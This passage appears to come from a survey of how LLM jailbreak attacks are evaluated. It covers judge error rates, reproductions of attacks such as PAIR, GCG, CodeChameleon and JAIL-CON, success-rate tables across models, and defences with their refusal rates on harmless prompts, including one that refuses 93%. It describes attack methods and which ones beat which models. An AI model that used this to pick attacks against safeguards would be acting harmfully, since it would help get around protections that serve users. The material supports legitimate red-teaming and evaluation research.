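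The correction cannot be used if TPR and FPR are equal, because the formula then divides by zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states that the two rates must differ. A judge with equal rates marks successful and failed attacks as successes equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about the true success rate.

A small gap between the two rates also makes the corrected rate less precise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the corrected rate grows with the inverse square of the gap. The gap is 0.34 for rule matching and 0.87 for GPT-4-turbo, so if chance moves the measured rate by two percentage points, the corrected rate moves by about six points under rule matching and just over two under GPT-4-turbo.

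The most serious problem is that error rates from one set of responses may not apply to another. If rule matching gives a new attack 30%, the formula returns an impossible true rate of minus 30%. Often, though, the result looks plausible even when the error rates are wrong. For example, the 16% from GPT-4-turbo implies a true ASR of about 1% if the judge's FPR on this attack's responses is 15%, but about 15% if the FPR is 2%. The same issue can distort comparisons between target models, because a judge may make more mistakes on one model's style of answer than on another's.

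The formula also assumes one verdict per query, whereas PAIR gets up to 25 attempts by default in EasyJailbreak. If all 25 responses are useless and the judge has a 7.35% chance of passing each one, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.9265²⁵, or 85%. The judge's mistakes on similar responses are probably correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but an attack that stops at the first "yes" clearly benefits from those mistakes.

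*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence on both problems. Its team ran five methods, including direct requests, on 100 HarmBench queries and four open models. People then labeled 6,642 of the responses that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22% (the paper's text swaps the percentages for "harmful" and "harmless"). The team also tried four other judges on a balanced selection of these responses, and they often did little better than chance. For instance, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1's answers to direct requests and 58% of the time on those from a larger Gemma model.

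These results are a strong reason not to apply judges' error rates from one attack and model to another. They do not show that judges are close to useless in general, because the team labelled only responses that had already passed one judge, which excluded the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right.

Human checking lowered the ASR most for Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a query. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest measured ASR of all the attacks, but the lowest after the team multiplied each rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged responses that people confirmed). This simpler correction removes false positives but doesn't add back successes the judge missed. The team also suggests collecting several flagged responses for each query before counting that query as broken.

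### JailbreakEval and the case for many judges

If judges make different mistakes on different material, a toolkit could let users choose among them. Ran and colleagues took this approach in JailbreakEval, which the Tsinghua group released in June 2024. It evaluates a file of questions and answers that the user supplies, perhaps from EasyJailbreak, and doesn't run attacks itself. The user picks one or more judges, which can be lists of refusal phrases, text classifiers, chat models with instructions for judging, or a vote among several judges. The software reports the share of attacks judged successful, the time and tokens used, and the share of responses that the judge scored. If the file includes human labels, it also reports how well the judge agrees with them.

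Ran and colleagues argue that harmfulness is too flexible a concept for any single automated judge to fit every context. They tested 20 judges and one voting ensemble on 5,000 attempts from two human-labeled datasets, Safe-RLHF and JAILJUDGE. The table shows some of the results (recall is another name for TPR).

| Judge | Safe-RLHF accuracy | Safe-RLHF recall | JAILJUDGE accuracy | JAILJUDGE recall |
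|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG's refusal phrases | 59% | 99% | 72% | 94% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 47% | 9% | 68% | 3% |
| GPTFuzzer's classifier | 71% | 57% | 82% | 59% |
| Beaver-7B classifier | 89% | 87% | 82% | 58% |
| OpenAI chat model, best instructions | 79% | 69% | 90% | 75% |
| Vote of five judges | 81% | 70% | 86% | 70% |

No judge performed best on both collections. Beaver-7B was the best on Safe-RLHF but missed 42% of the successes in JAILJUDGE. GPTFuzzer's classifier was right 90.5% of the time in EasyJailbreak's test, but only 71% and 82% of the time on these two collections.

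The table also shows that accuracy can mean little by itself. OpenAI's moderation service found 3% of the successful attacks in JAILJUDGE but still reached 68% accuracy, because most of the responses there came from failed attacks. The service looks for harmful language in general, so it can miss a dangerous answer written in neutral words.

A vote among the five judges with the best average performance did worse than the best single judge on each collection. Ran and colleagues suspect that the weaker judges in the group lowered its performance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests another cause, since its judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong by the human labels. PandaGuard, a later Chinese framework, also measures how much judges disagree, but judges that share the same weaknesses can agree and still be wrong.

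These results support checking a judge on the data it will be used to score. They are weaker evidence against using a common judge. If two teams each choose the best judge for their own data, both may get accurate results, but their ASRs won't be comparable if they define success differently.

### Noise at every stage

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to the whole testing process, which it divides into datasets, algorithms and evaluation. It argues that noise at each stage can make fair comparison impossible.

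Common datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some teams use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%. This interval assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that new prompts resemble those tested, so the real uncertainty is larger.

At the algorithm stage, Beyer and colleagues show how much small coding decisions affect the success rate. Llama 2 begins every response with an invisible white-space token (a token is the unit of text that a model processes). After 250 steps, GCG succeeded on 91% of the prompts when their code took this token into account and on 63% when it did not. On Llama 3.1, several sensible ways of setting up the same attack gave results from 71% to 85%, and leaving out the system prompt lowered the rate to 47%. None of these mistakes causes an error message. A shared framework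 can fix such a detail for all its users, but it can also give them all the same wrong result.

At the evaluation stage, the attack success rate (ASR) also depends on which judge scores the responses. Beyer and colleagues scored almost 5.3 million responses from ten attacks and 25 models with two popular judges, HarmBench's classifier and a StrongREJECT model. The two judges' ASRs differed by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models. Because the gap varied, the choice of judge could change how attacks or models ranked.

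They also re-examined a published comparison between OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By their reading of the published chart, o1 withstood 87.5% of the harmful prompts and Claude 78.9% according to an automated judge, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.004). A human check of the same benchmark put the figures at 92% and 90%, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.38). The automated judge had underestimated both models' resistance, but Claude's by more.

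To reduce these problems, Beyer and colleagues recommend larger datasets, error bars, equal budgets for competing attacks and results from more than one judge. They also ask anyone who proposes a new attack or defence to check about 100 responses by hand.

The paper also presents the opposing view. Small datasets let researchers with little computing power try ideas quickly, and 50 prompts are enough if the effect is large. Language is ambiguous, so a perfectly objective judge may be impossible, and automated judges, which researchers keep improving, are the only practical option at scale. Other areas of machine learning, such as image generation, have advanced despite flawed measurements. On this view, perhaps researchers should worry less about judges and look inside the models, since a capable model might deliberately hide what it can do.

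These are good arguments that the field can make progress with noisy tests, but they are much weaker support for a particular ranking. A test on 50 prompts can show that a new attack with a 90% success rate is better than an older one with 20%, but it cannot show which of two attacks is better when they score 45% and 50%.

### Judging against written guidelines

Newer judges give a language model a list of specific things to look for in a response, instead of asking whether the response is harmful overall, to leave less room for interpretation.

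For GuidedBench, Huang and colleagues collected 1,823 questions from six datasets and kept 200, most of them in revised form. They then wrote a guideline for each question that lists the facts and steps an attacker would need, with 4.3 scoring points on average. Six safety experts reviewed the guidelines. The judge only has to check which points appear in the response:

score for one query = scoring points found / scoring points listed

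ASR = average score over all queries

A response with two of four points therefore counts as half a success. Under this formula an ASR of 30% could mean that 30% of the queries got complete answers and the rest got nothing, or that every answer was 30% complete.

Huang and colleagues tested ten attacks, including some with claimed success rates above 90% elsewhere. The best, AutoDAN, averaged 29% across two Llama models. The judge probably explains only part of this drop. They also removed questions that the models would answer without an attack, and partial credit lowers the score of harmful but incomplete answers.

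Their comparison of judges on the same responses is more informative. The judges based on language models ranked the attacks in roughly the same order with or without guidelines, whereas judging by a list of refusal phrases almost reversed the ranking of the black-box attacks. Guidelines reduced false positives considerably. On five kinds of failed response, the guideline judge's false positive rate was 4% to 9%, compared with 13% to 64% for HarmBench's classifier. These rates are approximate because a language model picked out the failed responses, and a few of them contained some harmful material.

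Guidelines also made the verdict depend less on which language model was the judge. Huang and colleagues say the variance between models fell by at least 76%, although their table implies 73% for one component of StrongREJECT's score. In a check of 700 cases, the main judging model agreed with one human expert 97% of the time and with another 95% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other.

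This method doesn't extend easily to a new dataset, because someone has to write and review a guideline for every query. All points count equally, even if an attacker could easily look up three of them and only the fourth is secret. The judge checks whether each point is present, so a response could mention them all and still get the details wrong. A complete set of guidelines also partly answers the queries, so the team restricts access to the dataset.

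*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* independently supports structured judging, though it did not test GuidedBench. It compares six judges on two human-labeled collections, using the same underlying language model for the five that need one. The most accurate was JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. Its accuracy was 92.3% on the first collection and 95.2% on the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT came second on both. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did noticeably worse. On the second collection, about a third of the responses it counted as successes were failures.

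The team that developed JADES also built the first collection, which may have favoured JADES, but JADES also came first on the second, which another team built. Both collections are in English and cover models no newer than GPT-4o mini, so JADES's advantage may not carry over to current systems.

Even a detailed checklist needs a rule for which scores count as a successful attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, defines which scores count as a violation in a separate document from the scoring instructions. Annotators score each response on "Legitimization" and "Enablement", which appear to mean how far it presents the harm as acceptable and how far it helps someone carry it out. Because the documents are separate, MLCommons can change the threshold without changing the scoring instructions, and a reader who prefers a stricter definition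 of success could in principle apply it to the same scores.

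## EasyJailbreak's results and whether re-implemented attacks match the originals

In early 2024, Zhou and colleagues ran eleven of EasyJailbreak's twelve recipes against ten models. They used queries from AdvBench and the settings from each attack's original paper, and had GPT-4-Turbo score the final responses. The models date from 2023, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. The table gives the ASR in percent.

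| Model | JailBroken | DeepInception | ICA | CodeChameleon | MultiLingual | Cipher | AutoDAN | PAIR | GCG | ReNeLLM | GPTFuzzer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100 | 66 | 0 | 90 | 100 | 80 | 45 | 19 | 12 | 87 | 35 | 57 |
| GPT-4 | 58 | 35 | 1 | 72 | 63 | 75 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 33 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6 | 8 | 0 | 80 | 2 | 61 | 51 | 27 | 46 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
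| Llama 2 13B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 67 | 0 | 90 | 72 | 13 | 46 | 69 | 41 | 37 |
| Vicuna 7B | 100 | 29 | 51 | 80 | 94 | 28 | 100 | 99 | 94 | 77 | 93 | 77 |
| Vicuna 13B | 100 | 17 | 81 | 73 | 100 | 76 | 97 | 95 | 94 | 87 | 94 | 83 |
| ChatGLM3 | 95 | 33 | 54 | 92 | 100 | 78 | 89 | 96 | 34 | 86 | 85 | 77 |
| Qwen 7B | 100 | 58 | 36 | 84 | 99 | 58 | 99 | 77 | 48 | 70 | 82 | 74 |
| InternLM 7B | 100 | 36 | 23 | 71 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 86 | 10 | 67 | 92 | 71 |
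| Mistral 7B | 100 | 40 | 75 | 95 | 100 | 97 | 98 | 95 | 82 | 90 | 99 | 88 |
| Average | 76 | 32 | 32 | 80 | 76 | 74 | 75 | 63 | 47 | 70 | 65 | 63 |

Llama 2 7B had the lowest average, at 31%, and Mistral 7B the highest, at 88%. GPT-4 averaged 33% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 57%. The 110 results in the table average 62.8% overall, but the paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion give the figure as 60%.

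### How far ten models support the conclusions

The overall figure, which Zhou and colleagues call an "average breach probability", is a mean across the attacks and models they tested. It is easy to misread as the chance that a given model fails under attack, but it depends heavily on which attacks and models are included. The two OpenAI models and the two Llama 2 models average 40%, while the other six average 78%.

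Average success rates understate the risk because an attacker wouldn't pick a recipe at random. The best recipe against GPT-4, Cipher, succeeded on 75% of the queries, and every other model had at least one recipe that succeeded on 80% or more. CodeChameleon, which encrypts the query and supplies the code to decrypt it, succeeded 80% of the time against Llama 2 7B, even though the average success rate against that model was low.

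The paper also reports a "relative security advantage" for closed models, which averaged 45% compared with 66% for open ones. The closed group consists of two models from one company, and the open Llama 2 models did better than that group, averaging 34%. The comparison includes GCG, a white-box attack that can't run directly on OpenAI's models, so the prompts used on them presumably came from an attack on some other model. Leaving out GCG narrows the gap between open and closed models from 22 points to 19, by the table's figures. How much safety training a developer did may well matter more than whether it published the weights, but ten models are too few to settle this. *HarmBench* (2024), published a month before EasyJailbreak's paper, covered 33 models and 18 attack methods.

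Zhou and colleagues are more cautious about model size, claiming only that a larger model is not necessarily safer. The 13B versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna both had slightly higher average ASRs than the 7B versions. But the larger Llama 2 model was more vulnerable to only four attacks, less vulnerable to five and equally vulnerable to two. Most of the difference for Vicuna comes from Cipher, whose ASR rose from 28% to 76%.

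The team planned to test Llama 2 70B next. *Bag of Tricks* (Xu, Liu and Liu, 2024) tested AutoDAN and PAIR on all three sizes of Llama 2. AutoDAN's success rate fell from 32% on the 7B model to 14% on the 13B and 10% on the 70B, while PAIR's rose from 8% to 10% and then 14%. These results fit the claim that size alone does not predict resistance, at least within the Llama 2 family.

Zhou and colleagues also say that prompt optimization is slow but succeeds more often on the Llama 2 models. On Llama 2 7B, the five optimization attacks took a combined 764 hours and had an average success rate of 37%. That was higher than the average for MultiLingual and Cipher, the two encoding attacks that the team discusses alongside the running times. But with CodeChameleon included, the encoding attacks averaged 48% on this model without a long search.

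### Two versions of the results

The results table on EasyJailbreak's website differs from the one in the paper. It omits CodeChameleon and lists JailBroken twice. The rows for GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B are each one cell short, so most of their figures appear under the wrong attack. The missing cell is probably AutoDAN's, because under that assumption the row averages are correct and most of the other figures match the paper.

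For Llama 2 7B, the website gives AutoDAN 25% and PAIR 52%, while the paper gives AutoDAN 51% and PAIR 27%. The figures are nearly reversed, so someone may have swapped the labels in one of the tables. The team calculated the website's column averages using 25% for AutoDAN and 52% for PAIR, so if the mistake is on the website, it came before that calculation.

Swapped labels would not explain all the differences. GPTFuzzer's rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo is 86% on the website and 35% in the paper, while Cipher's rate on ChatGLM3 is 32% on the website and 78% in the paper. The team may have rerun or rescored some attacks between the two versions. EasyJailbreak's figure for PAIR on Llama 2 7B is 27% in one source and 52% in the other, so researchers who cite it should say which source they used.

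### Rebuilding attacks from their papers

Zhou and colleagues did not compare their results with those in the original papers. They kept the original settings, but their code could still behave differently from the original. A more direct test is the reproduction gap, the ASR of a re-implemented attack minus the ASR its original paper reports.

*Jailbreak Foundry* measures this gap for 30 attacks. The team, from the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Tsinghua University and the University of Melbourne, released its system in February 2026 and revised the paper in July. Language-model agents do the programming:

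- A planner (Gemini 3 Pro) reads the attack's paper, including the appendices, and writes out its steps, prompts and default settings.
- A coder (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) turns the plan into a module for a shared harness and tests that it runs.
- An auditor (GPT-5.1 Codex) compares the code with the plan line by line, without running it, and returns it for changes if anything is missing or different.

If the original researchers published usable code, the agents use it to fill in details missing from the paper. The agents had such code for 22 of the 30 attacks. They took 28 minutes on average to produce a module.

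The team then ran each module in the original paper's setting, with the same dataset, the same target model and, where feasible, the same judge. If a paper reported several settings, the team chose one, usually with the most recent GPT model. If the module's ASR was more than 10 points below the published figure, another agent, Claude Code, looked for the cause and attempted one repair.

### How closely the rebuilt attacks matched

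The mean reproduction gap was only +0.26 percentage points because positive and negative gaps largely cancelled out. The mean absolute gap, which better shows how far a typical module was from the original, was 5.7 points. (Recalculating the gaps from the reported and reproduced rates in the paper's table gives 5.9, because three of the listed gaps do not match those rates.) Eighteen of the attacks came within 5 points of the published rate, which is good agreement for tests that depend on randomly generated text.

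The largest shortfall was 16 points, for ISA, an attack that rewords a request to disguise its intent. The largest overshoot was 20 points, for a version of SATA, which masks the harmful keywords in a request and has the model fill them in. The team attributes the overshoot partly to better handling of failed attempts. The higher score may be an improvement for someone who wants a strong attack, but it is as inaccurate a reproduction as a 20-point shortfall would be.

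The repair step also raises the mean, because only shortfalls triggered it. Six attacks were repaired, and their average gap improved from −16.2 to −7.6 points. This adds about 1.7 points to the mean across all 30 attacks, which would otherwise have been about −1.5. Four other attacks overshot by more than 10 points, but this did not trigger a repair. The system also keeps a repaired version if it scores at least as high as the old one, so a lucky second run can look like a successful repair.

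A mean gap of −1.5 points would still be small. The bias matters more for individual attacks, because a user who uses one module for a comparison needs that module to be accurate, and errors in the other 29 don't offset its own.

### What the original code adds

*Jailbreak Foundry* rebuilt five attacks with and without access to the original code. The mean ASR was 66.5% when the agents had only the paper and 86.3% when they also had the code. The code added 48.6 points for GTA, an attack that places the model in scenarios from game theory, but only 5.3 points for EquaCode, which relies mainly on a template.

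Using code clearly made these attacks stronger, but it is less clear that it made them more faithful to the originals. The five original papers report a mean of 77.0%. The versions built without code fell about 10 points below that mean, while those built with code exceeded it by about 9. The team chose some of the five attacks because they had shown the largest gains over their papers, so the results may exaggerate the typical effect.

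Across the full set of attacks, the difference is smaller but in the same direction. Based on the rates in the paper's table, the mean gap was +2.0 points for the 22 attacks with code and −4.5 for the eight without it. The two groups contain different attacks, so the lack of code may not be the only cause. Still, papers often leave out details such as the number of retries, the message format or the handling of invalid answers, and a programmer who has to guess will sometimes guess wrong. EasyJailbreak's developers faced the same problem in 2024, without agents to search through the old code.

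### Checks beyond the success rate

Two programs can have the same ASR for different reasons, so *Jailbreak Foundry* compared some of the modules with the originals in more detail. For Past-Tense, which tries new wordings until one works, it traced three requests through both programs. Both succeeded on the same two requests and failed on the third, although on one request the rebuilt version needed three attempts and the original needed one.

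They also audited four attacks on eight criteria, such as control flow, prompts and search budget, and all four passed. DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction, scored 16 out of 16 with a gap of +0.4 points, while ReNeLLM scored 13 with a gap of +13.5. One difference was that the rebuilt ReNeLLM used a fixed temperature, while the original drew a new one for each call. The auditors considered this minor, and it may be, but they did not test whether it contributed to the higher ASR.

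TrojFill scored 15 out of 16 but fell short of its published rate by 6.3 or 9.5 points, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. The team suspects that differences in how the programs ran or communicated with the models caused the gap. So a sizeable gap, including one for an EasyJailbreak recipe, doesn't prove that someone rebuilt the attack incorrectly.

The quality of the modules also depends on which agents build them. GTA's ASR fell from 100% to 46% when the team replaced the planner with another model, Kimi K2.5, but only to 94% when they removed the planner entirely. A bad plan was evidently worse than none, because the coder treats the plan as authoritative even where it is wrong.

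### Thirty attacks on newer models

Most of the attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* came out after EasyJailbreak. *Jailbreak Foundry* ran all 30 attacks against ten models, using the same AdvBench queries and GPT-4o judge for each. Each attack kept the budget from its own paper, so the comparison doesn't control for token use. PAIR and GTA, for example, used far more tokens per query than ReNeLLM.

Attack success rates on GPT-5.1 averaged 29.5% and ranged from 0% to 94%. Six attacks never succeeded, including DeepInception, which had reached 35% on GPT-4 in EasyJailbreak's test. The 94% came from a version of JAIL-CON, an attack that makes the model work on two tasks at once. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, so these figures don't describe its current models.

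As in EasyJailbreak's results, a model with a low average attack success rate can still have a serious weakness. The open model GPT-OSS-120B had a mean of only 9.1%, and half of the attacks never worked on it. But Mousetrap, which hides a request behind a series of decoding steps, succeeded 82% of the time. By contrast, every attack succeeded on at least 50% of the queries against GPT-3.5-Turbo.

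*Jailbreak Foundry* also draws conclusions about types of attack, but these are less well supported. On GPT-5.1, attacks that try many independent variants averaged 50.9%, while attacks that learn from the target's responses averaged 26.8%. On GPT-4, the attacks that learn from responses did better. This apparent reversal depends on one method, JAIL-CON. Two of the five attacks in the first group are versions of it, and they scored 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1. The other three average about 24%, slightly below the attacks that learn from responses.

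All 30 attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* work only on text and do not use gradients, so its results do not test EasyJailbreak's version of GCG, a gradient-based attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* lists white-box attacks as future work in its slides for the 2026 ICML conference.

### Three attacks in two frameworks

EasyJailbreak and *Jailbreak Foundry* both report results for PAIR, DeepInception and ReNeLLM on GPT-4. *Jailbreak Foundry* took the original figures below from the attacks' own papers.

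| Attack on GPT-4 | Original paper | EasyJailbreak | Gap | Jailbreak Foundry | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 62.0% | 20% | −42 | 64.0% | +2.0 |
| DeepInception | 41.6% | 35% | −7 | 42.0% | +0.4 |
| ReNeLLM | 58.9% | 38% | −21 | 72.4% | +13.5 |

EasyJailbreak's rates are lower for all three attacks. The difference is smallest for DeepInception, which puts the query into a fixed template. PAIR and ReNeLLM both search for a working prompt, so two implementations can differ in more settings. This may explain their larger differences, but three attacks are too few to confirm it.

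Several conditions differed between the two tests:

- **Target model.** Zhou and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The *Jailbreak Foundry* paper gives the name GPT-4 without a version.
- **Queries.** Both teams used AdvBench, but they may have used different selections from it.
- **Judge.** Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the instructions from GPTFuzzer. The *Jailbreak Foundry* team used GPT-4 and tried to follow each original paper's own criteria.
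- **Budget.** EasyJailbreak's PAIR recipe makes at most 25 attempts by default. *Jailbreak Foundry* used the budget from the original paper.

Judge error is unlikely to explain the result for PAIR. At the error rates that Zhou and colleagues measured for GPT-4-Turbo, a true success rate of 64% would produce a measured rate of about 63%. The error rates would have to be very different on PAIR's responses to produce a measured rate of 20%. A lenient judge inside the attack could have lowered the measured rate more by ending the search too soon.

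EasyJailbreak's 20% result for PAIR could come from a programming error, different test conditions, or both. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), which all six of PAIR's authors also worked on, reports that PAIR succeeded on only 34% of queries against GPT-4, even with up to 90 attempts per query. This was 28 points below PAIR's original result, but the JailbreakBench test used a later version of GPT-4, a different set of 100 harmful requests and a different judge. Only a test that changed one condition at a time could identify the cause of EasyJailbreak's lower result.

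### Llama 2 7B in four studies

Llama 2 7B was a standard target for years, so it allows a wider comparison. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) retested it with their own versions of eight attacks and scored the responses with three judges. They state that they were not trying to reproduce the original papers' scores.

| Study | Queries | Judge | PAIR | GCG | AutoDAN |
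|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | AdvBench | GPT-4-Turbo | 27% | 46% | 51% |
| Chao and colleagues | JailbreakBench | Llama 3 70B | 0% | 3% | – |
| Xu and colleagues | AdvBench | GPT-4 | 6% | 2% | 32% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | Refusal phrases | 88% | 34% | 4% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | Trained classifier | 60% | 4% | 0% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's criteria | 8% | 18% | 0% |

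PAIR's ASR ranges from 0% to 88%. Some of this range is due to the judge, since Nguyen and colleagues got both 88% and 8% in the same test with different judges. But even when the judge is a capable language model, results range from 0% to 27% for PAIR and from 2% to 46% for GCG. The ranking also varies, with GCG doing better than PAIR in EasyJailbreak's test but worse in the one by Xu and colleagues.

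Chao and colleagues attributed GCG's lower success rate in their test than in earlier reports mainly to harder queries and a more conservative judge. Those factors don't explain all of the difference from EasyJailbreak's result, because Xu and colleagues also used AdvBench and a GPT-4 judge, and GCG succeeded only 2% of the time in their test. Implementation details probably matter too, such as the invisible token that Beyer and colleagues investigated. Even with that token mishandled, GCG did better in Beyer and colleagues' test than in any test in this table.

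The table therefore can't show which team implemented GCG correctly, but it does show that no one can predict a test's result just from knowing that it ran GCG on Llama 2 7B.

### How settings move the results

Xu and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in Guangzhou, built JailTrickBench to investigate eight experimental settings. Four concern the target model: its size, fine-tuning, system prompt and chat template (the format that separates the user's message from the model's answer). The other four concern the attack: the model that writes the prompts, the length of any added text, the budget and the kind of harm requested. The project also tested defences, and its 354 experiments took about 55,000 GPU hours.

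A system prompt with safety instructions reduced PAIR's attack success rate on Llama 2 7B from 16% to 0%, and AutoDAN's from 28% to 0%. On Vicuna 7B, which has weaker safety training, PAIR's rate fell from 68% to 32%. A team that leaves out the safety prompt can easily give its attack full credit for success that is partly due to the missing prompt.

The chat template also affected the results. AutoDAN succeeded on 14% of queries against Llama 3 8B with the model's default template, but on 68% with a plain one. A framework that supports many models has to format messages correctly for each, and this result suggests that a formatting mistake could inflate the ASR substantially.

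GCG is sensitive to the length of the string it adds to the query. According to a GPT-4 judge, its ASR was 2% with the usual 20 tokens and 60% with 70. The ASR also rose with more steps, from 4% after 150 to 30% after 600. PAIR showed no clear benefit from a larger budget in the same study, but the choice of language model to write the prompts mattered. Xu and colleagues found an ASR of 8% with Vicuna 13B and 30% with GPT-4.

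Settings can also reinforce each other. Against Vicuna 13B with a safety prompt, PAIR succeeded 18% of the time when Vicuna wrote the prompts with a budget of 60 attempts, and 80% of the time when GPT-4 wrote them with a budget of 100. A results table could list either version simply as PAIR.

Across Xu and colleagues' experiments, the ASR for PAIR on Llama 2 7B without a special defence varies from 6% to 16%. Most of the rates are multiples of two percentage points, which would fit a sample of 50 queries, so a difference of a few points means little. The jumps from 2% to 60% and from 18% to 80% are too large to dismiss as noise.

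Nguyen and colleagues showed that a change in budget can reverse a ranking. They compared DeepInception with an attack that repeatedly rewords the request, testing both on Vicuna 7B. When DeepInception got one response per query and the rewording attack got up to 25, the rewording attack won 64% to 32%. When both got at most five, DeepInception won 66% to 16%. The second test also cut the rewording attack's separate searches from five to one, so the smaller number of responses may not explain the whole change.

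They then sent each of 50 requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times, with no attack and at a common default temperature. One attempt per request had produced no successes under any judge. After 100 attempts, the strictest judge counted at least one success for 50% of the requests, while an informal manual check suggested 42%.

EasyJailbreak's table has no baseline that repeats the unaltered query. Some of its recipes, such as GPTFuzzer and PAIR, try again after a failure, so part of their success may come from asking more often. To separate this effect from that of the altered prompts, a tester would have to repeat the unaltered query as many times as the attack tries, at the same temperature and with the same judge.

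## Chinese frameworks after EasyJailbreak

EasyJailbreak runs its attacks on models without added protection. Companies usually add filters and safety instructions to a model before releasing it, so a tester also needs to know which attacks still work against these defences and how often the defences block harmless requests. Later Chinese frameworks addressed these questions, then expanded to cover dozens of models, new test sets, images and the software that connects a model to tools.

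### AISafetyLab adds defences

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *AISafetyLab*, combined attacks, defences and judges in one package. The team, from Tsinghua University and Beihang University, released it in February 2025. (The first author is not the Zhang who worked on JADE.)

Eleven of AISafetyLab's 13 attacks are also in EasyJailbreak. AISafetyLab omits CodeChameleon and adds two attacks that append text to a query. LAA finds this text by random search, and AdvPrompter trains a language model to write it. Like EasyJailbreak, AISafetyLab divides an attack into four parts, but they are initialization, mutation, selection and feedback, with no constraint. The feedback part guides the attack as it refines its prompts, which suits PAIR better than EasyJailbreak's mutator slot does. Zhang and colleagues also dealt with differences in how models split text into tokens, the kind of detail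 that greatly affected GCG in Beyer and colleagues' tests.

AISafetyLab has 16 defences. Three retrain the model, and the other 13 work while the model is in use. Of those 13, six screen or change the prompt, five change how the model produces its answer, and two check or correct the answer. Users can run several of the 13 at once. AISafetyLab also has seven judges, two that use rules and five that use models.

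In an initial test, the team ran all the attacks on Vicuna 7B, a model with weak safety training, first without a defence and then with each defence in turn. They used 50 harmful requests from HarmBench and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses. They also measured how often each version of the model refused harmless prompts from XSTest that resemble dangerous ones. The table shows some of the results.

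| Defence | What it does | Average ASR | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.2% | 5.2% |
| Prompt Guard | Screens prompts with a classifier | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Goal Prioritization | Tells the model to put safety first | 10.2% | 17.6% |
| Robust Aligned | Removes parts of the prompt and checks the rest | 11.8% | 93.2% |
| Self Evaluation | Checks the answer with a language model | 12.9% | 29.2% |
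| Safe Unlearning | Trains the model to lose harmful knowledge | 14.8% | 20.0% |
| Erase and Check | Removes tokens and checks the rest | 23.1% | 99.6% |
| Perplexity filter | Rejects improbable text | 35.1% | 5.2% |

Robust Aligned refused nearly every harmless prompt, as the last column shows, although the other columns make it look like one of the best defences. Refusing this often in everyday use would make a model useless, however safe it was, but XSTest is hard by design, so users with ordinary questions would probably meet fewer refusals.

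Defences also changed the ranking of the attacks. GCG succeeded on 82% of the requests against the unprotected model but averaged 18% across the defences, while JailBroken fell only from 46% to an average of 38%. Someone testing a protected product would therefore choose different attacks from someone testing the bare model.

The test covers one weak model. It uses 50 requests, so a rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. Zhang and colleagues also warn that some of their comparisons may be unfair. DeepInception, for example, still scored 40% under Safe Unlearning and 42% under Self Evaluation. Many of the responses were just fictional stories or repetitions of the question, so Llama Guard had evidently counted some useless answers as successes.

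### PandaGuard and its 49 models

In May 2025, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) released PandaGuard, which they built at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They treat a jailbreak test as a system with four participants: an attacker, a defender, a target model and a judge. They write the developer's goal as

minimize over M and D: E[J(D(M, P′))], with P′ = A(P)

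The attacker A turns a query P into an adversarial prompt P′. The target model M answers with the defence D in place, and the judge J scores the result. A developer wants the lowest expected score across all queries. Shen and colleagues use the formula only to organize their tests and do not try to solve it. It shows that a success rate depends on the attacker, model, defence and judge together, so a tester can change one and hold the others fixed.

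Users set the combination in a configuration file and can change the attack or the judge without editing code. PandaGuard can also run a protected model as a chat program or an online service, so a company could deploy the defence it tested.

The framework has 19 attacks and 12 defences. For their main experiment, Shen and colleagues ran all the attacks and nine of the defences on 49 models, with 100 queries from JailbreakBench. This took about 3 billion tokens. Without defences, the attacks had average success rates below 3% against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and above 20% against DeepSeek-R1 and a small Qwen3 model. Newer models were not consistently safer, and Qwen3 models could do worse than the older Qwen2.5.

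Defences generally reduced the success rate by a third to a half. However, some used up to five times as many tokens, and some lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests by up to 25%, effects that AISafetyLab's test did not measure. One defence, paraphrasing, uses a language model to reword each prompt before it reaches the target. Shen and colleagues consider it a practical compromise.

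### Why PandaGuard's rates are so low

The best attack in PandaGuard's test, a random search method, succeeded only 24% of the time on average. AIM, an old role-play template from a public website, came second with 15%, and Past-Tense came third with 13%. By contrast, the average over all attacks and models in EasyJailbreak's results was 63%.

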